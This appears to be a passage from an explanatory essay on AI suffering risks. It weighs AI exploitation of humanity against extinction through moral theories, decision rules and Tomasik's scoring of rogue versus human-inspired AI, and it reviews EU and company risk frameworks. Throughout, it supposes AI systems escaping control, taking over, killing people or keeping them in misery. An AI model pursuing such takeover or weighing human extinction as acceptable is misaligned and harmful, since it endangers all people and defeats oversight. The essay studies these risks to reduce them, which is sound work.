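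Whether exploitation could be 12.5 times as bad as extinction depends partly on how long it lasts. Suppose people alive today have about 40 good years left on average. Extinction takes away those years. Exploitation takes them away too and adds bad years, so to be 12.5 times as bad, it must add suffering equivalent to losing 460 good years per person. If it lasts 40 years, each year has to be 11.5 times as bad as a good year is good. If the AI keeps the population going for 460 years, each year only has to be as bad as a good year is good.

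Counting future people makes extinction look worse relative to exploitation. If humanity would otherwise have 10^20 happy future lives, both extinction and exploitation would prevent them. Exploitation would then have to create more than 10^21 equally miserable lives to reach the same factor, and the AI would have to spread its victims far beyond Earth to do that.

The chance of a takeover matters much more when the question is whether to build advanced AI at all. Score extinction as −1 and exploitation as −12.5, and treat every other takeover as neutral. In the first row of the table, the expected loss is 0.1, so building the AI is worthwhile if success, which has an 80% chance, is at least one eighth as good as extinction is bad. If the chance of a takeover is 50%, success has to be half as good as extinction is bad. (Bostrom's argument about when to launch a superintelligence is a calculation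 of this second kind, limited to people now alive.)

Someone deciding what to work on also needs to know how much difference the work would make. Suppose the same amount of money could either remove a hundredth of the extinction risk, lowering the chance of extinction by 0.05 percentage points, or remove a quarter of the exploitation risk, lowering the chance of exploitation by 0.1 percentage points. Preventing exploitation would then be the better choice if it were more than half as bad as extinction. Nobody has reliable figures for how much such work achieves, but few people work on s-risks, so early projects might achieve more than another project on a crowded problem.

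### How moral views rank the outcomes

Evidence can't settle how much worse exploitation is than extinction, because that is a moral question. Four invented outcomes show how far the answers differ:

- A vast future has 10^18 people, of whom 99.9% are happy and 10^15 live hellish lives.
- In comfortable disempowerment, AI rules and 8 billion people live well.
- In extinction, an AI kills everyone quickly.
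- In exploitation, an AI keeps 10 billion people in misery for a thousand generations, which makes 10^13 hellish lives.

| Outcome | Classical utilitarian | Rights-based | Strictly suffering-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vast future | Best | Acceptable only if nobody forces the minority into misery or keeps them there | Worst |
| Comfortable disempowerment | Second | Denies people control over their own lives | Second |
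| Extinction | Third | Violates everyone's right to life | Best |
| Exploitation | Worst | Violates nearly every right for as long as it lasts | Third |

Classical utilitarians add up happiness and subtract suffering. Sotala and Gloor explain that classical utilitarians treat the two as symmetrical, so 10^20 happy lives are as good as 10^20 miserable lives are bad. On this view, the happy majority in the vast future easily outweighs the rest.

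Rights-based views don't add lives together in this way, so they give no simple ranking. On these views, causing suffering is directly wrong if people or animals have a right not to be made to suffer needlessly. It can also be wrong indirectly, for example because a mind in agony with no way out has lost its autonomy. On most such views, the happiness of others can't justify either wrong.

The strictly suffering-focused column may look bizarre, since it puts extinction first and the mostly happy future last. It follows from counting only suffering, because the vast future has a hundred times as many hellish lives as the exploitation outcome. Most people with suffering-focused views hold something milder. Sotala and Gloor describe four ideas that lead people to such views:

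- Helping someone matters more the worse off they are, a view called prioritarianism.
- Making existing people happy matters more than creating new happy people. Given a choice between helping a million people in pain and bringing ten million happy people into existence, someone with this view helps the million.
- No amount of happiness elsewhere can make up for suffering as bad as torture.
- Happiness is really the absence of suffering, so creating more happy beings has no value in itself.

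The second idea is compatible with wanting to prevent extinction, because killing people who want to live is bad for them. Someone who holds it could put comfortable disempowerment first. But the idea is difficult to turn into a consistent theory, and Sotala and Gloor cite the philosopher Hilary Greaves on this.

People also disagree about what makes extinction bad. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) separates the process of dying out from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, only the process can be bad, because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. Further-loss views also count the loss of everything humanity would have gone on to do and enjoy. Pro-extinctionist views hold that the world would be better without people, though most supporters agree that a violent end would be terrible.

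The equivalence and further-loss views disagree about an unlikely case in which a superintelligence uses honest arguments to persuade everyone not to have children, and humanity dies out over 120 years. On an equivalence view, nothing bad would have happened. On a further-loss view, it would be a tragedy, possibly worse than billions of violent deaths that left survivors to rebuild. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between 99% and 100% of people dying is much greater than that between peace and 99% dying, because humanity has no future if everyone dies.

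Some writers also define "humanity" broadly enough to include machines. Bostrom uses it to mean intelligent life that began on Earth. Torres points out that, by this definition, an AI could kill every member of our species without causing "human extinction", because the AI would be intelligent life from Earth. So two people can agree that humanity must survive even if one of them would accept a future without people.

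### Maxipok and maximin

Because the values are so disputed, some philosophers prefer simpler rules. Bostrom proposed maxipok, the rule of maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. People can apply it without estimating how good the best futures are, but it treats all catastrophes as equally bad.

Maximin is the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Bostrom rejected it because extinction is possible whatever people do. If every action has the same worst case, people following maximin would do whatever would be best if extinction were coming, and they might as well party "as if there were no tomorrow".

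Sotala and Gloor reply that this argument works only if extinction is the worst case. If mass suffering is worse, following maximin means trying to avoid that instead, which is sensible. They don't reject maxipok as Bostrom wrote it, because a future of mass suffering could also count as an existential catastrophe. But they object that people who discuss existential risk mostly think about extinction and forget that some catastrophes would be worse.

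Two invented policies show how the rules can conflict:

| | OK outcome | Extinction | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Policy B | 92% | 7% | 1% |

Maxipok favours Policy B, which has the better chance of an OK outcome. Maximin favours Policy A, because its worst case, extinction, is less bad than Policy B's. If an OK outcome has a value of zero, expected value favours Policy A when exploitation is more than three times as bad as extinction, and Policy B when it is less than three times as bad.

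A weakness of the revised argument for maximin is that no real policy reduces the chance of mass suffering to exactly zero. Every action therefore has the same worst case, and Bostrom's objection applies again. The rule that Sotala and Gloor need is closer to "make the worst outcomes as unlikely as possible". But someone who followed this rule strictly would accept a large increase in the risk of extinction to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of something worse. The rule is useful as a reminder to check how each plan affects the worst outcomes, but it is a poor rule to follow on its own.

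### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Expected value has a similar problem, because a large enough harm can outweigh everything else however unlikely it is. A one-in-a-trillion chance that an AI creates 10^25 miserable minds, the number Bostrom thought one star could support, amounts to an expected 10 trillion miserable lives. That is over a thousand times the number of people alive today. Assuming even more minds raises the expected harm further, so critics object that such scenarios shouldn't dictate what people do.

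Liu and Writer (a pseudonym), who wrote the script for an animated video about s-risks, answer that people sensibly guard against small risks all the time. An American's chance of dying in a car accident in the next year is around 1 in 10,000, but people still wear seatbelts because they are easy to use and effective.

The seatbelt comparison shows that a small risk can be worth preventing, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Researchers know the risk of dying in a car because they have records of millions of accidents, and they know that seatbelts reduce it. Someone who guesses that a scenario has a one-in-a-trillion chance could easily be wrong by a factor of a million, and may not know whether their work makes the scenario more or less likely. Work on s-risks can also take up a career, whereas fastening a seatbelt takes two seconds.

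Another possible reply is to ignore any risk below a certain probability, such as one in a million. This stops the most extreme cases from dominating the decision, but the result depends on how finely people divide the risks. A thousand separate scenarios, each with a chance of just under one in a million, add up to a risk of almost one in a thousand. Liu and Writer similarly say that any particular story about mass suffering may sound unlikely while the stories together are still worrying.

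The best reply is that the probabilities may not be tiny. The 0.4% in the worked example is 40 times the risk of dying in a car in a given year, and some people put the chance of an s-risk at around 1%. These are guesses, but a critic who thinks the true figure is one in a trillion needs an argument for that too. A critic who distrusts enormous numbers should also distrust some of the best-known arguments for preventing extinction, which depend on futures with 10^58 happy digital people, as Torres describes.

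Some researchers think the quality of the future should get at least as much attention as whether humanity survives. Liu and Writer explain this with an analogy from David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, which compares human futures to lottery tickets. Preventing extinction is like buying more tickets, while preventing s-risks is like making each ticket worth more. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and an average future is worth 10 points, raising the chance to 85% adds 0.5 points to the expected value, while raising the average to 11 points adds 0.8. If the average future has negative value, raising the chance of survival lowers the expected value.

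### Tomasik's comparison of controlled and uncontrolled AI

Most people would prefer AI that shares human values. In the 2014 essay *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik examined whether such AI would also cause less suffering. He scored the ways in which a typical rogue AI and a "human-inspired" AI might cause suffering, using arbitrary units in which negative numbers stand for suffering. He calls the scores "made-up".

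| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Worker programs and other internal parts that can suffer | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Extreme projects that people would think crazy | −10 | |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | | −100 |
| Wild animals that environmentalists insist on preserving | | −0.2 |
| Simulations of nature | | −3 |
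| Sadists with access to computing power | | −15 |
| Discoveries in physics that let the AI create far more of everything | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

The human-inspired AI scores slightly worse on suffering than a typical rogue AI, although people have more empathy. Empathy lowers the suffering score for experiments, just as it has led laboratories to reduce the pain of animals. But people might want far more conscious simulations, including violent games and realistic worlds in which spiders eat insects. Their plans are also more varied than making paperclips, so carrying them out would probably take many more minds, some of which could suffer. An AI that only makes paperclips might need few sentient workers once its factories were running, because the same simple steps would work every time.

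These totals can't show which AI would be better. If the score for simulations that people value were −80 instead of −100, the human-inspired AI would have the better total. The two entries about physics depend on discoveries that may be impossible, and leaving them out gives −110 for the rogue AI and −158.2 for the human-inspired AI. The −80 for experiments is also uncertain. Tomasik thinks an AI might need detailed simulations because ecosystems and brains are too complicated for simple models, but he also argues that it probably couldn't simulate a planet exactly on a computer smaller than the planet.

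Tomasik leaves the question open, says the analysis has "huge error bars", and acknowledges that considerations missing from the list could outweigh everything on it. Tomasik also discusses, but doesn't score, the danger of a near miss, such as an almost aligned AI that fills the universe with damaged copies of people. If people kept control of the AI, they would probably notice and fix the mistake.

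The comparison also leaves out happiness. A classical utilitarian would need a second table for it, in which the human-inspired AI would presumably do much better. For someone who cares only about suffering, the comparison is a reason not to assume that keeping people in control is enough. But it is not a good reason to want a rogue AI, because the difference between the totals is far smaller than their uncertainty.

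### Would human extinction be better for animals?

People kill roughly 1.9 trillion land animals and fish every year, and some conclude that animals would be better off without them. Put as an argument, the claim is:

1. People cause animals more suffering than they prevent.
2. If people died out, that suffering would stop.
3. Nothing equally bad would replace it.
4. So human extinction would be better for animals.

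The first two premises are plausible for farmed animals. The third is much weaker, especially if AI causes the extinction. An AI that killed people for the planet's resources would probably kill wild animals too, and it might then create a far greater number of sentient programs that suffered. If the AI broke down and left Earth to the animals, the result would depend on whether wild animals' lives are good or bad on balance, which nobody knows.

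Even people who think the world would be better without humanity rarely want anyone to end it by force. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement asks people to stop having children and opposes any method that causes suffering or shortens lives. The philosopher David Benatar likewise accepts only voluntary extinction. Torres found almost no supporters of extinction who advocate killing everyone, apart from fringe groups such as the Gaia Liberation Front.

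Someone convinced that human extinction would be good for animals could be wrong about the facts or the ethics. Surviving people could still close animal farms later, but nobody could correct the mistake after extinction. One objection is that waiting also does irreversible harm, because trillions of animals die in the meantime. A person who gives even modest weight to fish might conclude that this harm outweighs the loss of humanity. But the same person would also have to consider the possibility that wild animals' lives are bad, that future people would help them, or that a takeover would lead to something worse. An action that can't be undone is very hard to justify when it is so unclear whether it would do more good or harm.

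**Rights.** Killing 8 billion people would violate their right to life even if it helped others. Even if farmed animals are victims whom people may use force to defend, that force has to be directed at those responsible and can't do more harm than necessary. Most of those killed would be people with little or no say in how farms operate, including young children, and there are many less drastic ways to help chickens. This argument doesn't apply to people who choose not to have children.

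**Cooperation.** Nearly everyone wants humanity to survive and would also like to prevent mass suffering. Sotala and Gloor argue that when a measure reduces the risk of extinction but increases the risk of mass suffering, or the reverse, looking for a measure without that trade-off is better than starting a conflict between value systems. People who care mainly about suffering are a small minority and need others' help. If they tried to make extinction more likely, they would lose that help and give everyone else a reason to oppose them, even on projects both sides could have supported.

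If people died out, nature would lose the only known animals that could deliberately reduce the suffering in it. Parasites, hunger and predators could then go on causing that suffering for hundreds of millions of years. This argument has force only if people would help, and so far they have done very little. They might even spread the suffering by taking wildlife to other planets.

In the comments on the forum version of Liu and Writer's script, one reader asked whether human extinction could be desirable if it prevented an s-risk. Another repeated an argument that the gap between the worst futures and an ordinary one is probably much larger than the gap between an ordinary future and one without people. If so, someone who wants to reduce suffering should try to make the worst futures less likely rather than make extinction more likely. A third thought that extinction could in theory be better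 than a future of mass suffering, but that many actions that raise the risk of extinction would also raise the risk of mass suffering. For example, a world war could kill everyone, or it could rush several countries into building badly aligned AI.

### What official lists of risks include

Governments and companies mostly leave mass suffering and animal welfare out of their main lists of AI risks. For example, the first International AI Safety Report (January 2025), written for governments by a large group of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, covers malicious use, malfunctions such as bias and loss of control, and wider effects on areas such as jobs, privacy and the environment. It has no separate category for mass suffering or animal welfare.

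The European Union goes a little further. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, has a safety chapter for developers of the most advanced models. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also compile their own list of other possible risks, drawing on examples that include "non-human welfare", privacy, the environment and democratic processes.

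A developer must therefore consider animal welfare when making the list, but can decide that the risk isn't serious enough to pursue. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the most capable models, have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread widely. A model that helped thousands of farms crowd more chickens into each shed might meet the last two conditions but not the first, if less capable models could do the same.

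The rules on reporting accidents don't mention animals. A developer has 10 days to report that a model contributed to a person's death, and 15 days if it contributed to serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment. If an AI system cut off the ventilation in a shed and 100,000 chickens suffocated, the developer would presumably report the loss as damage to property.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's page on the code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

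Many AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares five of these frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, with the EU code's requirements. The 2025 versions concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and, in most cases, AI that automates AI research or escapes control. None has a main category for animal welfare or mass suffering. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example written for an imaginary developer, includes non-human welfare among the risks the developer reviews. Companies could evidently do the same easily, though listing a risk doesn't mean anyone would test for it.

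Textbooks have a similar gap. Grey and Segerie discuss suffering risks only in an optional note. They call a risk catastrophic once it affects about 10% of the world's population, a measure that counts only people.

*The moral blind spot in AI governance*, a paper from researchers who want to reduce suffering, argues that this neglect comes from society's values rather than technical difficulty. It warns about misuse and misaligned AI, especially AI that escapes human control after learning values that give too little weight to suffering. It recommends that governments and developers prioritize preventing suffering, assess how AI systems affect suffering, keep AI under responsible human control and cooperate internationally.

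Officials could reply that loss of control is already on most of their lists, and that preventing it would also prevent many of the worst scenarios. This is a fair answer for suffering caused by a misaligned AI, but it doesn't cover an AI that stays under control and helps its owners run harsher farms or cruel simulations. Officials also have a reason to start with dangers they can test for. A laboratory can measure whether a model helps someone make a virus, but there is no agreed test for whether a program suffers.

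### Measures that different views can support

If people with different values can agree on what to do, they don't need to settle how bad exploitation is compared with extinction. Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for measures that reduce one or both risks without increasing either.

Their first suggestion is general alignment work. A classical utilitarian would support it because it protects a happy future, and a defender of rights would support it because it makes a violent takeover less likely. People with suffering-focused views have more reason to hesitate because of near misses. They might prefer work that keeps an AI correctable over work that gives it a detailed but possibly flawed picture of what people value.

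Slowing a race between developers or countries is easier for everyone to support. A developer with more time can test more carefully, and rivals who trust each other are less likely to build AI systems that threaten one another. People mainly disagree about how long a delay is worth the benefits they would miss.

If alignment fails, an AI could switch to a simpler fallback goal, such as doing very little so that people have time to find the fault. Sotala and Gloor think it is much easier to give an AI a goal that avoids terrible futures than one that produces the best possible future, because producing the best future requires getting many details right. Different groups would still have to agree on when the AI should switch, and a fallback goal of reducing suffering would alarm people who fear extinction.

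People also disagree about some measures that look helpful. Tomasik suggests favouring designs that would do less harm if they escaped control. If an AI did escape, he would much rather it were trying to minimise something than maximise it. An AI that wanted only to eliminate cancer would have little reason to fill the galaxy with worker programs. But it might decide to kill everyone who could get cancer, so people who care most about survival would object unless the design also prevented that.

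Research into what makes a mind suffer has few opponents. It could help developers avoid building programs that suffer, and help people judge which animals need protection and whether worries about digital minds are justified. Game theorists could also study how an AI should respond to threats, which would help people avoid blackmail.

A minimum rule against cruelty might also attract wide support. A superintelligence could settle disputes about the future in a seemingly fair way by giving every living person a planet or a galaxy to use as they liked. Sotala and Gloor warn that without rules, some owners would almost certainly torture others there. A ban on torture would take almost nothing away from everyone else. Enforcing it would require inspecting private territories, and people who value liberty would want strict limits on those inspections.
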